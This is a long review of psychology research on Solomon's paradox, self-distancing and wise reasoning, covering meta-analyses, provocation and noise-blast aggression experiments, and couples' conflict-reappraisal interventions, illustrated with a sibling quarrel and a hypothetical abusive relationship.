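Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined six articles containing 20 separate samples. The average gap was d = 0.317, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.209 to 0.424. (The abstract misprints the interval as 0.828 to 0.852, which doesn't contain the estimate.) With a gap of this size, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one thinking about a friend's conflict would score higher about 59% of the time. The average conceals large differences between kinds of study:

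| Kind of study | Samples | Average gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 participants | 9 | 0.475 |
| More than 100 participants | 11 | 0.222 |
| Questions like those of Grossmann and Kross | 5 | 0.610 |
| SWIS | 15 | 0.225 |
| College students | 10 | 0.432 |
| Working adults | 9 | 0.209 |

The difference between the results from small and large samples may be a sign of publication bias. With 50 people in each group, a gap has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, whereas with 200 in each group 0.2 is enough. If researchers tend to publish only significant results, the published small studies will be those that happened to find big gaps. Lin and colleagues did not test for this bias because they had so few studies. Such tests are weak with few studies, but without one, the figure from the larger samples is a safer guide than the overall average.

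The difference between instruments is harder to interpret. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* suggests that people who rate themselves keep a first-person perspective, while outside judges do not. But the judges in Grossmann and Kross's experiments only counted outcomes, and participants rated themselves on the other three components. At least four of the five samples in that row also come from Grossmann and Kross, whose work predates the SWIS. The larger gap may therefore be due to their vivid stories of betrayal rather than their scoring method.

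The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Fourteen of the 20 samples are from research at Nanjing Normal University, where Lin and colleagues work, and the other six are from the two papers by Waterloo psychologists and their collaborators described above. One of the Nanjing papers, *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022), addresses the objection that the items about other viewpoints might produce the gap by themselves, because anyone thinking about a friend's quarrel is already an outsider. When Xu and colleagues removed those items from the SWIS, their 399 American participants still rated the remaining strategies as more useful for friends' conflicts than for their own.

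Newer data also point to a small gap. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, published in November 2026, the gaps were about 0.2 and 0.3 in two American samples.

### People who show little or no gap

Huynh and colleagues thought people who care about more than their own interests might reason equally well about their own conflicts and other people's. They measured this pursuit of virtue with five statements, including "I would like to contribute to others or the surrounding world". In their first study, students with high scores rated the wise strategies about equally useful for their own conflicts and their friends', while students with low scores rated them less useful for their own.

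The second study showed a similar pattern, which the original article reported as significant. The researchers later found an error in their analysis, and the corrected result narrowly missed significance (p = .067). They also had participants affirm their values to strengthen virtuous motives, but this had no effect on the ratings. It is therefore unknown whether becoming more virtuous would help people reason better about their own conflicts. Some people may give admirable answers both about their motives and about how to handle conflict, which could produce the same pattern.

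The Chinese participants in *Awe and Wise Reasoning* showed almost no gap, scoring 3.92 for their own conflicts and 3.97 for friends' in one study, and 4.00 and 4.03 in another. The researchers suggest that Chinese culture encourages people to treat those close to them as part of themselves, so a friend's quarrel doesn't feel distant. This would fit the distance account, but the difference between the countries could be chance (p = .33 in the first study). Lin and colleagues also found no significant difference between Chinese and Western samples, where the gap averaged 0.257 and 0.400 respectively.

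A third study in *Awe and Wise Reasoning* found a result that the distance account does not easily explain. The study asked 321 Chinese adults to recall either an ordinary experience or one that had filled them with awe, such as seeing a magnificent landscape. Those who recalled an ordinary experience showed no gap between their wise reasoning scores for friends' conflicts and for their own. Recalling awe raised scores for friends' conflicts but not for people's own, which created a gap. Yet awe is supposed to make people feel small and less absorbed in themselves, so it should have helped most with their own conflicts.

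### How self-distancing is thought to work

Self-distancing means thinking about one's own experience as an outside observer would. People try to understand a bad experience because understanding is supposed to help, but they often end up brooding and feeling worse. Kross and his colleague Özlem Ayduk call this the "self-reflection paradox" in *Making Meaning out of Negative Experiences by Self-Distancing*, and they developed the theory behind self-distancing to explain it.

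According to the theory, the outcome depends on the person's viewpoint. An immersed person replays the event through their own eyes, which psychologists call recounting. Ralph hears Dawn's voice again, remembers each thing she said, and gets angry again. A distanced person spends less time on the sequence of events and more on what the event meant as a whole, which psychologists call reconstruing. Ralph might notice that Dawn has raised the matter every year for six years and that this was the first time she acted alone. Reconstruing should help people reason wisely because it brings in other people's reasons, earlier events and possible futures, which a replay of one phone call leaves out.

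The theory seems to imply that the more people recount the details of an event, the less they reconstrue it, or see it differently. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, 462 university students, mostly born in Singapore, wrote about a recent upsetting experience and rated how much they had done each. The two ratings were not negatively correlated, so people can apparently do both.

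Some researchers explain the shift with construal level theory, which holds that people picture near things concretely and distant things abstractly, but a recent large test found little support for it. In *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated two well-known experiments and added two of their own. The effect of distance in time on abstract thinking fell from d = 0.92 in the original study to 0.08, and the effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, until the researchers controlled for how positive the answer options sounded. The experiments did not test what happens when people refer to themselves by name, so self-distancing may still work, but abstract thinking is no longer a safe explanation of why it would.

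Wise reasoners may need concrete thinking as well as abstract thinking. Grossmann, Peetz and colleagues (2024), in *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete*, studied 1,151 people in North America and Britain. Participants reported whether they had thought about a social difficulty abstractly (for example, as one of many similar experiences), concretely, or both. Each kind of thinking was associated with higher wise-reasoning scores, and the association for abstract thinking was stronger when people also thought concretely. People who switched more between the two also scored higher. These are correlations between self-reports, but the result makes sense, because Ralph needs to see the quarrel as part of a long family history and also needs to know what is on the invoice.

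The psychologist Edward Watkins has a rival theory, in which concrete thinking is the healthy kind. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* (Cova, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) compares his work with Kross and Ayduk's. Watkins holds that people who ask why something bad happened end up making gloomy generalisations ("my family never respects me"), whereas those who ask how it happened, step by step, are more likely to find something they can do. In clinical trials, training people in this concrete style reduced symptoms of depression. Kross and Ayduk think that asking why is also useful, as long as the person does it from a distance.

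The two theories may conflict less than they appear to, because "concrete" thinking can mean either reliving the hurt of Dawn's remark or working out what to say to her tomorrow. Cova and colleagues point out that Watkins's own descriptions of concrete thinking include both. Self-distancing might plausibly reduce the reliving without reducing the planning, though neither side had tested its proposals against the other's.

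Mood seems to contribute a little. Xu and colleagues found that people who considered a friend's conflict felt slightly more positive and slightly less absorbed in themselves than those who considered their own. These differences explained only a small part of the gap in wise reasoning, which fell from 0.23 points to about 0.16 when the researchers accounted for both.

### Ways of creating distance

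Researchers induce self-distancing in three main ways. The first is third-person language, which Grossmann and Kross used in their experiments. Ralph would ask himself, "Why is Ralph so angry about this bill?" The second is observer imagery. Ralph would picture the phone call as if he were watching himself from across the kitchen. The third is distance in time. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, a study of fear and risk-taking during the pandemic, participants stepped back from a frightening event by imagining their lives ten years in the future.

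Imagining the future, watching from across the room and using third-person language probably don't all have exactly the same effect. Asking people to imagine the future is close to telling them to expect change, and asking them to watch from across the room is close to telling them to take an outsider's view. Both are components of wise reasoning, so higher scores on them may be partly due to participants following the instructions. An instruction to use third-person language doesn't name any component, so gains in compromise or humility after it are more informative.

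Many experiments also combine methods, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. The students in Singapore, for example, both imagined watching their "distant self" and wrote in the third person. Research on emotion suggests that the method may matter. Across 48 studies, self-distancing slightly weakened emotional reactions, and the effect was larger when people used both images and words than when they used images alone or pronouns alone. None of the experiments on Solomon's paradox described here compared these three methods, so it is unknown whether the same ranking holds for wise reasoning.

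### What else changes when the problem is someone else's

An adviser differs from the person in the quarrel in more than distance, and two of the other differences could raise the adviser's score for wise reasoning without any better thinking. Solomon's paradox therefore does not by itself show that distance makes people wise.

An adviser usually knows less about a conflict than the person in it. Grossmann and Kross measured humility partly by asking how important it was to have more information. A student whose friend has been betrayed does lack information about that relationship, so it is accurate to rate more information as important. Knowing less can also make more outcomes seem possible. Someone who has lived with a partner for three years may know that he will never apologise, while a friend still thinks he might. In Huynh's first study, the gap was largest for intellectual humility,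 as we would expect if advisers were just reporting that they knew less.

The adviser also has less to lose. Participants in the second infidelity experiment rated whether a person should put the well-being of the relationship above their own interests. Someone judging another person's relationship can agree without giving anything up. A betrayed partner who disagrees gets a lower score for compromise, but may have judged correctly that the relationship should end. Similarly, Ralph could advise a friend to pay half of a $4,000 bill without having to pay any of it himself.

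People who thought about their own problem in the third person scored higher than those who thought about it in the first person, even though both groups had the same partner, the same knowledge and the same stake. This is the best evidence that viewpoint itself matters, because less information and lower stakes can't explain the difference. They might still explain the part of the gap that distancing didn't close in the third experiment.

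This evidence has limits. The comparison group had been told to say "I" and "me" as much as possible, which may have made them more self-absorbed than usual. Grossmann and Kross reply that North Americans normally think about themselves this way, but the benefit over uninstructed thinking could still be smaller than the study found. The events were also imaginary, so the effect may not carry over to real ones. In one study in *It Happened to a Friend of Mine*, 378 young British women wrote about their worst sexual experience in either the first or the third person. Writing in the third person made no detectable difference to how they evaluated it, although taking a friend's perspective had made a difference in earlier studies with hypothetical encounters. That research concerned whether women recognise an assault, not wise reasoning, but it is a reason to test the effect on real conflicts.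 Grossmann and other colleagues later did so in a training study in which people kept a third-person diary, with more encouraging results.

More distance isn't always better. Students in the second infidelity experiment didn't benefit from distancing themselves further from a friend's problem, and in the third only the younger adults clearly benefited. Cova and colleagues note that distancing can be harmful when it becomes a habitual way of avoiding an experience. An adviser who feels no connection to the family might see every side of the headstone quarrel but not care enough to think it through.

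A better test would give the adviser and the person in the quarrel the same facts and make them share the consequences. If the adviser still reasoned more wisely, viewpoint would be the likely reason. The test should also check whether the advice worked, since these studies scored people's reasoning or their opinion of strategies but didn't track how the conflicts ended. Until someone does this, the evidence gives Ralph more reason to ask what he would tell a friend in his position than to let a friend decide for him, because he can take a friend's viewpoint and still use what he knows about Dawn.

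## Self-distancing, anger and aggression after provocation

Grossmann and Kross asked people to think about a betrayal that had never happened. Someone who has just been insulted is in a harder position, because they are already angry and may have a chance to retaliate within seconds. If self-distancing works only in quiet reflection, it won't help Ralph while Dawn is shouting at him on the phone. Psychologists have therefore provoked people in the laboratory, told some of them to self-distance, and measured how angry they felt and how harshly they treated the person who had provoked them.

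### Why going over an insult can make it worse

After the call, Ralph may spend the whole evening thinking of what he should have said and going over Dawn's earlier offences. Psychologists call this anger rumination. *Trait mindfulness and aggressive behavior in physical education undergraduates* defines it as a tendency to replay episodes of anger, with attention to the provocation, its causes and revenge. Ralph keeps returning to the same few thoughts, though he may feel that he is coming to understand the quarrel.

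Rumination could lead to aggression by keeping hostile thoughts active, so that the next ambiguous remark sounds like an attack. Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012), in *Flies on the wall are less aggressive*, compare rumination to using gasoline to put out a fire. Rumination could also weaken self-control. According to the "multiple systems model", which *Longitudinal associations between cybervictimization, anger rumination, and cyberaggression* applies to hostility online, repetitive thinking takes up mental capacity that people need to hold back an angry impulse.

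Evidence from daily life fits both ideas. In *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors*, participants were more likely to report aggressive ideas and behaviour when they ruminated more. Anger predicted only aggressive ideas on the following day. But a worse insult would cause more rumination and more aggression, so only an experiment can show whether the way people think about a provocation affects their aggression.

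Ralph could handle his anger in other ways. He could distract himself by turning on the radio, suppress the anger by keeping his voice level while still thinking that Dawn is a bully, or vent it by shouting or punching a cushion. Self-distancing differs from all of these because he keeps thinking about the quarrel but looks at it from a different perspective. Powers and LaBar (2019) also distinguish distancing from distraction on the grounds that someone who uses distancing still attends to the event and processes it.

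That matters when Ralph has to keep talking to Dawn and can't distract himself. Mischkowski also argues, in Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions, Study Finds* (2012), that anger returns once a distraction ends. His experiments had no distracted group, so they can't support that claim. How distancing starts may affect whether it turns into avoidance. Wallace-Hadrill and Kamboj (2016), in *The Impact of Perspective Change As a Cognitive Reappraisal Strategy on Affect*, distinguish deliberately taking a third-person view, which may help, from slipping into one spontaneously, which studies of psychological disorders link to avoidance.

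The evidence against venting is stronger. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by g = 0.63. (Hedges' g is the standardised difference d with a correction for small samples.) In Scientific American, the researchers advised readers not to spend money on a "rage room", where customers smash things with baseball bats.

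### The anagram experiments

Mischkowski and colleagues told 94 college students that the study was about the effects of music on problem solving, creativity and emotion. The students listened to intense classical music while they tried to solve 14 difficult anagrams, with seven seconds for each, and gave their answers to an experimenter over an intercom. The experimenter kept interrupting to tell them to speak up. After the twelfth anagram, the experimenter complained about having to say this a third time and asked, "Can't you follow directions?" (Jarrett, 2012, *Beat anger by imagining you're a fly on the wall*).

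The students then spent 45 seconds replaying the scene in their minds, supposedly for a separate task about music and feelings. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of them to see it again through their own eyes and analyse their feelings. Another 30 had to move back until they could "watch the situation unfold as if it were happening to the distant you", and then analyse their feelings. The remaining 36 replayed the scene without any instructions about viewpoint or feelings.

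To measure aggressive thoughts, the researchers asked all the students to complete 21 word fragments. In such tasks, a fragment like "ki__" can become "kiss" or "kill", and people with hostile thoughts should produce more words like "kill". The students also rated how angry, irritable, annoyed and hostile they felt. Healio's *‘Self-distancing’ effective at reducing anger in the moment* (2012) reports that the distanced students had fewer aggressive thoughts (p < .01) and less anger (p < .05) than the other two groups.

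The second experiment tested behaviour. This time the insults came from an unseen "student partner", who was really one of the researchers. After the same 45-second exercise, the students played 25 rounds of a reaction-time game against that partner. The winner of each round chose the volume and length of a noise blast that the loser heard through headphones. The 26 distanced students chose shorter and quieter blasts than the 27 immersed students and the 33 without instructions (p < .001).

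With groups of this size, a p-value below .001 implies a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations between the distanced students and the rest, if each student contributed one average score. That would be a large effect for a 45-second imagination exercise. But small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, and a few students could have influenced the result. Ohio State University reports 95 participants, while Healio's group sizes add up to 86, perhaps because the researchers excluded nine students from the analysis.

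The best feature of the design is the group that wasn't told which perspective to take. The experiments on Solomon's paradox compared distancing only with deliberate immersion, but here distancing also worked better than the perspective students took on their own. Mischkowski suggests that people who have just been insulted naturally immerse themselves in the insult. But the researchers told this group to replay the scene too, so the experiment doesn't show that Ralph would do better by distancing himself than by going back to the washing-up.

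### Athletes against an invented opponent

The noise game is based on the Taylor Aggression Paradigm, which dates from 1967. The original players believed they were giving each other electric shocks (Elson, 2014). Later researchers switched to noise, which is easier to use and raises fewer ethical problems.

*Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes* (Michel-Kröhler, Kaurin and colleagues, 2021) used the game with 40 competitive athletes at the University of Mainz in Germany. Each athlete played 30 rounds from a distanced viewpoint and 30 from an immersed one, in random order, with a five-minute break in between. Before each set, the athlete practised the viewpoint by writing about the present situation and about a time when someone had made them angry. An athlete named Petra would write "Petra gets very angry" in the distanced condition and "I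 get very angry" in the immersed one. The opponent was a computer program set to give long, loud blasts, and video clips showed a person reacting to each result.

The athletes chose blasts that were 0.55 points milder on a scale from 0 to 10 when they distanced themselves (95% CI 0.12 to 0.99, d = 0.33). The difference was almost the same in a comparison group of 40 psychology students, matched to the athletes on age, sex and general tendency to anger, although the students were much less aggressive overall.

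| Average score | Athletes, immersed | Athletes, distanced | Students, immersed | Students, distanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blasts (0–10) | 5.22 | 4.66 | 3.38 | 2.81 |
| First blast of the set (0–10) | 4.48 | 3.41 | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| Later blasts (0–10) | 5.24 | 4.71 | 3.41 | 2.82 |
| Anger after the game (1–5) | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.31 |

The game barely made anyone angry, since even the immersed players finished near the bottom of the anger scale. Anger rose significantly less in the distanced condition when Michel-Kröhler and colleagues analysed athletes and students together (p = .016), but not among the athletes alone. They measured anger with only two items, "hostile" and "irritable", which they admit capture it poorly.

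Players chose the first blast of each set before the opponent had done anything in that set, yet the athletes' gap between viewpoints was about twice as large on that blast as on the later ones. Self-distancing may have made the athletes milder in general rather than less reactive to provocation. Or they may have guessed what the researchers expected, which is easy for someone who plays under both sets of instructions. However, the first blast is a single choice, and every athlete had already been through 30 rounds of loud noise by the start of the second set. The students showed almost no gap on the first blast.

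The experiment also had no condition without instructions, so it can't confirm the most useful part of the 2012 result. But it does suggest that people can keep a distanced viewpoint during a contest, not only in a quiet pause afterwards. After every round, the athletes rated how well they were keeping to their viewpoint, and they reported doing equally well with both viewpoints.

### How far the 2012 result has held up

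The Mainz experiment supports the claim that self-distancing reduces aggression, but the reduction is much smaller than the 2012 p-value implies. The two differences aren't strictly comparable, because one is between different people and the other is between the same people under two instructions. Larger bodies of evidence, mainly on feelings, also point to a real but modest effect.

In *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues (2022) pooled 25 experiments in which 2,397 participants reflected on stressful events from their own lives. Self-distancing had an advantage over self-immersion of g = 0.19 (95% CI 0.05 to 0.33), but they judged the quality of the evidence too poor to be sure of any benefit. The 48 studies of self-distancing and emotion mentioned earlier give a similar figure, 0.26.

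*Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) found a larger average effect, 0.52, across 230 comparisons. The effect was 0.64 for basic emotions, which psychologists usually take to include anger, and 0.29 for self-conscious and similar emotions. This analysis covered psychological distance more broadly, whereas Murdoch and colleagues included only adults reflecting on real events in their own lives. Their figure is therefore the better guide to what Ralph could expect, though it isn't specific to anger.

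Most of the experiments that Murdoch and colleagues pooled do not show whether distancing helps or immersion harms. *Unpacking reappraisal*, a review of brain-imaging research, provides part of the answer. In its analysis of people's reported feelings, distancing reduced negative feelings compared with not trying to regulate them, although the size of the effect varied considerably between studies.

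Self-distancing has had weaker effects in real quarrels. In a preregistered experiment, 355 American adults wrote about an unresolved conflict with a partner, close friend or relative. Those who used their own name and pronouns such as "you" and "she" became calmer than those who wrote "I", but their negative feelings, including anger, did not fall any more than the other group's. The conflicts were about three months old on average, so some of the anger may already have faded. Still, a conflict with someone close is more like the headstone quarrel than provocation over an intercom is, and the sample was about four times as large as in either 2012 experiment.

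In *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, a 2026 experiment with about 150 participants, short exercises in joy or compassion changed neither people's anger nor their behaviour after a provocation. Participants did the exercises before the provocation, whereas Mischkowski's students thought about the insult itself from a distance after it happened. That difference might explain why only self-distancing worked, but no experiment here compared the two approaches directly. The provocation in the 2026 experiment was also weak. It raised anger only from 1.13 to 1.36, so there was little anger for any exercise to reduce.

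Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Mischkowski tested his students very soon after the provocation, and the Mainz athletes had a reminder of their viewpoint every round. Ralph will see Dawn again at Christmas. He might stay calmer until then if self-distancing leads him to reinterpret what she said, but if it only gives him a pause, the effect might wear off that night. An experiment that ends with the noise game can't show which of these happens.

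### What a noise blast measures

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. A loud blast fits the definition only if the player believes somebody will hear it. The Mainz athletes rated the credibility of the set-up at 3.18 out of 5, so many of them must have had doubts. A player who believes the opponent is real may also choose loud noise for reasons other than anger, such as distracting the opponent. Michel-Kröhler and colleagues suggest that athletes scored higher than students partly because they knew loud blasts would have no relevant consequences.

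Scoring is another weakness. As Elson notes, researchers can let players set the volume, the duration or both. They can then analyse the first blast, the later ones or the average, which gives them several chances to find an effect. Reassuringly, the Mainz researchers named the average of all the blasts as their main measure and found the effect there.

The game is also a poor model of a family quarrel because players can't ask the partner why he was so rude, complain to whoever is in charge, or apologise for mumbling. Their only way to respond well to an insult is to turn the noise down. Ralph, however, could respond well to Dawn by saying firmly that she should have asked before she ordered the stone. That might sound more hostile than silence but do more to settle the matter.

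### Calm, justified anger and wisdom

The students in the anagram experiments had good reason to be angry, since the experimenter had planned to insult them however loudly they spoke, though deafening a partner would have been an excessive response. According to the recalibrational theory, anger is a reaction to signs that another person gives too little weight to one's interests. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, published in December 2025, tested this theory by asking 225 people to imagine someone pushing ahead of them in a line for a telephone. Their anger averaged 5.88 at first. Among the 110 who then learned that this person had a lot to gain from cutting in, anger fell by 0.86 points.

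Those people calmed down because they had learned something about the other person's reasons, and they would have had less cause to if that person had pushed in for a trivial reason. Self-distancing doesn't require learning those reasons. Unless Ralph also used the calm to find out why Dawn had ordered the stone, self-distancing could reduce his anger whether she had acted out of spite or because the cemetery had set a deadline.

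Taking a wider view doesn't always make people calmer. In three experiments in *Emotions and the big picture* (2018), people whom researchers had put in a big-picture frame of mind showed a stronger preference for anger when it could help them reach a goal, both in imagined situations and in an economic game. These results count against treating the calmest response as the wisest, though they don't settle whether anger at injustice is a reason to refuse compromise.

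None of the provocation experiments scored wise reasoning, so we can't tell from them which response was wisest. Nobody asked the students whether the experimenter might have had a faulty intercom, what an onlooker would have thought, or how the two of them could have resolved the problem. A student who self-distanced might have chosen quieter noise blasts after considering the partner's side, or because the episode had come to seem unimportant. Coders would give credit for perspective-taking only in the first case, even if the blasts were identical in both.

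The experiment on real conflicts came closer, because it asked participants how responsible they and the other person were. Writing about themselves from a distance changed neither rating more than writing in the first person did. But it led participants to see the conflict as more beneficial to them than before, which might mean that they had learned from it or only that they had found a comforting way to see it.

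## Wise reasoning in close relationships

Ralph's quarrel with Dawn could end well in several ways. They could feel warmly towards each other again. They could repair the relationship, so that Dawn consults her brothers next time and they return her calls. They could agree on a fair way to split the bill. Or, if Dawn had spent years running up debts in her brothers' names, Ralph might be right to have nothing more to do with her.

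These outcomes don't always occur together. If Ralph pays the full $4,000 to keep the peace, Dawn may feel closer to him than she has for years, but the settlement is unfair to him. Researchers who study couples, friends and families mostly measure how people feel about each other and how good the relationship is. They rarely check whether a settlement was fair, and on their measures, leaving a relationship looks like a failure even when it is justified.

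### Asking before the quarrel

SWIS scores rely on people's memories of a conflict, and how the conflict ended may have affected those memories. Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann avoided this problem by asking people, before a conflict took place, how they were reasoning about it. Ellwood (2020) describes their two studies in *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict*.

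In the first study, 243 people described a conflict that they expected within the next two weeks. They rated how positive and how close they felt towards the other person, and the researchers assessed their outlook on the conflict for the five components of wise reasoning. Two weeks later, 196 of them reported that the conflict had happened. Those who had reasoned more wisely beforehand felt more positive about the other person and closer to them afterwards. They were also more satisfied with how the conflict had unfolded and found more meaning in it.

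The second study followed a similar design with 234 people. Those who reasoned more wisely beforehand again found more meaning in the conflict, and also felt it had been fairer. But fairness here meant how supported, valued, respected and understood they had felt, so Ralph could give Dawn the highest rating on all four and still pay more than his share.

Wise reasoning had no direct effect on the outcome of the conflict in either study. Peetz and Grossmann suggest that wise people may reflect better on their experiences rather than have better ones. Their results support a link with warmer feelings but not with better settlements. Similarly, Grossmann and colleagues found in the diary study that people forgave more on occasions when they reasoned wisely.

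Ellwood reports no effect sizes. With 196 people, a correlation of about .14 is enough for statistical significance, so wise reasoning may have accounted for as little as 2% of the variation in later closeness.

Asking beforehand removes the problem of memory, but other explanations remain because nobody assigned participants to reason wisely. For example, a mild disagreement with a reasonable friend is easier to think about wisely and also more likely to end well. The researchers suggest that wise reasoners felt closer because they found meaning in the conflict. But people reported meaning and closeness at the same time, so feeling close again may instead have made the quarrel seem worthwhile.

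### Seeing a marriage as a neutral third party

*A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel et al., 2013) reports an experiment, which provides better evidence about cause. The researchers followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area for two years. On average, the spouses were 40 years old and had been married for 11 years. Every four months, they rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second survey on, they also wrote a factual summary of their most significant disagreement since the previous survey.

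All the couples did the same things in the first year. The researchers then randomly chose half of them for an extra seven minutes of writing at months 12, 16 and 20, which makes 21 minutes in all. The spouses answered three sets of questions about the disagreement they had just described:

1. How would a neutral third party who wants the best for everyone think about it, and what good might that person find in it?
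2. What makes it hard to take this view, especially during a disagreement?
3. How could they manage to take it over the next four months, and how might it help?

Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year, it kept falling among the couples without the exercise. Among the couples who did the exercise, it levelled off but did not improve (p = .001 for the difference in slopes). Finkel and colleagues put the six ratings on a common scale, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Without the exercise, quality fell by 0.06 every four months, and the exercise offset 0.05 of that. Over a year the benefit adds up to about 0.15, which is small but good for a 21-minute exercise. Every rating except commitment showed a significant benefit on its own.

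Spouses who did the exercise also became less distressed about their conflicts, for example less angry at their partner's behavior. A statistical analysis suggested that this partly explained why their marriages did not deteriorate.

The first question in the experiment required spouses to take an outsider's viewpoint, which is one of the five components of wise reasoning. An outsider who wants the best for everyone also resembles Sternberg's wise person, who aims at a common good. Finkel and colleagues list wiser reasoning as one of many possible explanations, along with less blame, less reliving of the argument and less physical arousal. They don't know whether a neutral view is enough or whether the goodwill is essential. Nobody scored the spouses' writing for wise reasoning. If coders had rated it for humility, change and compromise, the researchers could have checked whether the spouses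 who reasoned most wisely benefited most.

### Shorter versions of the exercise

Later researchers tried to get the same benefit in less time. *Changing Perspectives* (McManaman, 2016) condensed the programme and added a group who took their partner's perspective instead of a neutral one. *Effects of a Brief Web-Based Interpersonal Conflict Cognitive Reappraisal Expressive-Writing Intervention* (Rodriguez, Stewart and Neighbors, 2021) used a single session during the COVID-19 lockdown. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of a Brief Conflict Reappraisal Intervention* (2024) tested a version for parents of young children.

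| Study | Participants | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel and colleagues | 120 married couples | Three 7-minute sessions, four months apart | Marital quality stopped falling |
| McManaman | Three groups of 37, 35 and 34 | Condensed to just over three months | No reliable benefit |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 716 American adults | One session of 5 to 8 minutes | Fewer and milder disagreements |
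| *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial* | 140 couples with children under six | Three sessions over nine weeks | Relationship quality fell only in the comparison group |

McManaman concludes that people need time to learn to take another perspective, but the other two short versions appeared to work, so a lack of time can't fully explain her result. The small size of her groups may matter more. With about 35 people in each, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the difference is nearly half a standard deviation, about three times the benefit that Finkel and colleagues found after a year. Her result doesn't confirm theirs, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

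The trial with parents gives better support, because it was larger and both partners rated the relationship. Markwell (2024) analysed its data in more detail in *Who Benefits from a Brief Online Couples Intervention*. The comparison couples' ratings fell by 0.019 points a week on a seven-point scale, and the programme offset 0.018 of that (p = .03), which added up to about 0.2 points by the end. Over the next three months, the ratings of couples who had done the exercise fell by 0.010 points a week relative to those of the comparison couples. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .21), but if it was real, it undid more than half of the benefit. It is therefore unclear whether the shorter programme has a lasting effect.

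The lockdown study measured conflict itself. According to the University of South Florida St. Petersburg, people who wrote from a neutral viewpoint reported fewer disagreements and fewer acts of aggression than the control groups. Less aggression is clearly good, but fewer disagreements may not be, since a couple may disagree less because they have solved their problems or because one of them has stopped raising complaints.

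The imaginary third party also may not be what helps. The comparison couples in Chicago, and those in the trial with parents, wrote down only the facts of their disagreements, so any constructive reflection might have helped as much. Emily Britton, Denise Marigold and Ian McGregor tested this in two online experiments, described in Dolan's *A surprisingly simple exercise can improve your relationship* (2024). In the first, 358 people recalled a serious conflict with their partner. Some then answered six broad questions, including why it had happened and how people should ideally handle such conflicts. They became less distressed and more confident about resolving the conflict than people who filled in a personality questionnaire.

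In the second experiment, 411 people answered either these simple questions or a longer set that included the neutral third party's view. Every group improved, and the longer exercises had no significant advantage. The researchers measured only immediate effects in people who were fairly satisfied with their relationships, so the third-party view might still help more over a year. The simple questions may also have prompted some wise reasoning. So far, there is little evidence that Ralph needs to imagine a neutral observer if he spends a few minutes asking himself why the quarrel happened.

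### What the other partner reports

A husband may sincerely believe that he has considered his wife's side while she thinks he never listens. Asking both partners partly checks for this, and two recent studies of intellectual humility did so. Jongman-Sereno, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Intellectual humility in romantic relationships*, studied 74 couples and found that those with humbler partners fared better. Dolan (2025), in *People with intellectual humility tend to handle relationship conflicts better*, reports that men's humility was linked to both their own and their partners' ratings of the relationship. Luciani, Sgambati and Ayduk (2024), in *Intellectual Humility Predicts Prosocial Conflict Behavior in Romantic Relationships*, studied 75 younger couples and found that people compromised and collaborated more when they were humble themselves or saw their partner as humble.

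These results fit those of Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) in *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict*, in which humbler students reported behaving more constructively towards friends and relatives. The link with the partner's ratings is more convincing than these self-reports, because a man's flattering view of himself can't directly raise his partner's score. But humility is only one component of wise reasoning, and causation could run the other way, since it is easier to admit a mistake to someone who won't use it against you.

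Other ways of rethinking a problem may not be associated with happier relationships. In the 2026 study *Examining the link between social emotion regulation and relationship satisfaction*, couples who more often reappraised upsetting events together were not significantly more satisfied (r = .18, p = .09).

### When one partner exploits the other

Most of the couples in these experiments were getting on well. Those in Chicago started with an average satisfaction of 6.0 out of 7. The trial with parents excluded anyone with a history of separation or divorce, and Prime, Muise and colleagues (2022) write in *Love Together, Parent Together (L2P2)* that they designed the programme for mild to moderate difficulties. Stanford SPARQ, a Stanford University centre that summarises research for the public, recommends the original exercise for relationships that aren't already in serious trouble. Markwell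 found that more distressed couples benefited as much as others, but the trial did not aim to recruit high-risk couples. We can't infer from these results what happens when one partner is abusing the other.

An imaginary case shows why the same habits could do harm. Nina's partner, Paul, controls their money and shouts at her when she goes out. She sees her friends eight evenings a month, and he wants her to stop. Nina tries to reason wisely:

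- She considers his perspective. His father was violent and his job is stressful, so she concludes that he can't help shouting.
- She is humble. When Paul says that she has exaggerated last week's row, she begins to doubt an accurate memory.
- She expects change, and takes his apology as a sign that it has begun.
- She looks for a compromise, and they settle on four evenings.

A few months later, Paul objects to the four evenings. They split the difference again and settle on two, then on one. Every agreement is halfway between what each of them wants at the time, but Nina has given up seven evenings and Paul has given up nothing. This happens because each negotiation starts from the last concession and Paul can punish Nina for refusing. Willa, the mother in Johnson and colleagues' example, would have even more reason to question a compromise here.

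Nina could use the same habits to protect herself. She can be humble about her forecast that Paul will improve while trusting what she saw and heard. If she considers how things have changed over two years, not just since the apology, she will notice that his demands have grown. Understanding how Paul thinks can help her predict what he will do if she leaves, which matters for her safety, and it doesn't oblige her to excuse him. She can also consider a compromise and conclude that no acceptable one exists.

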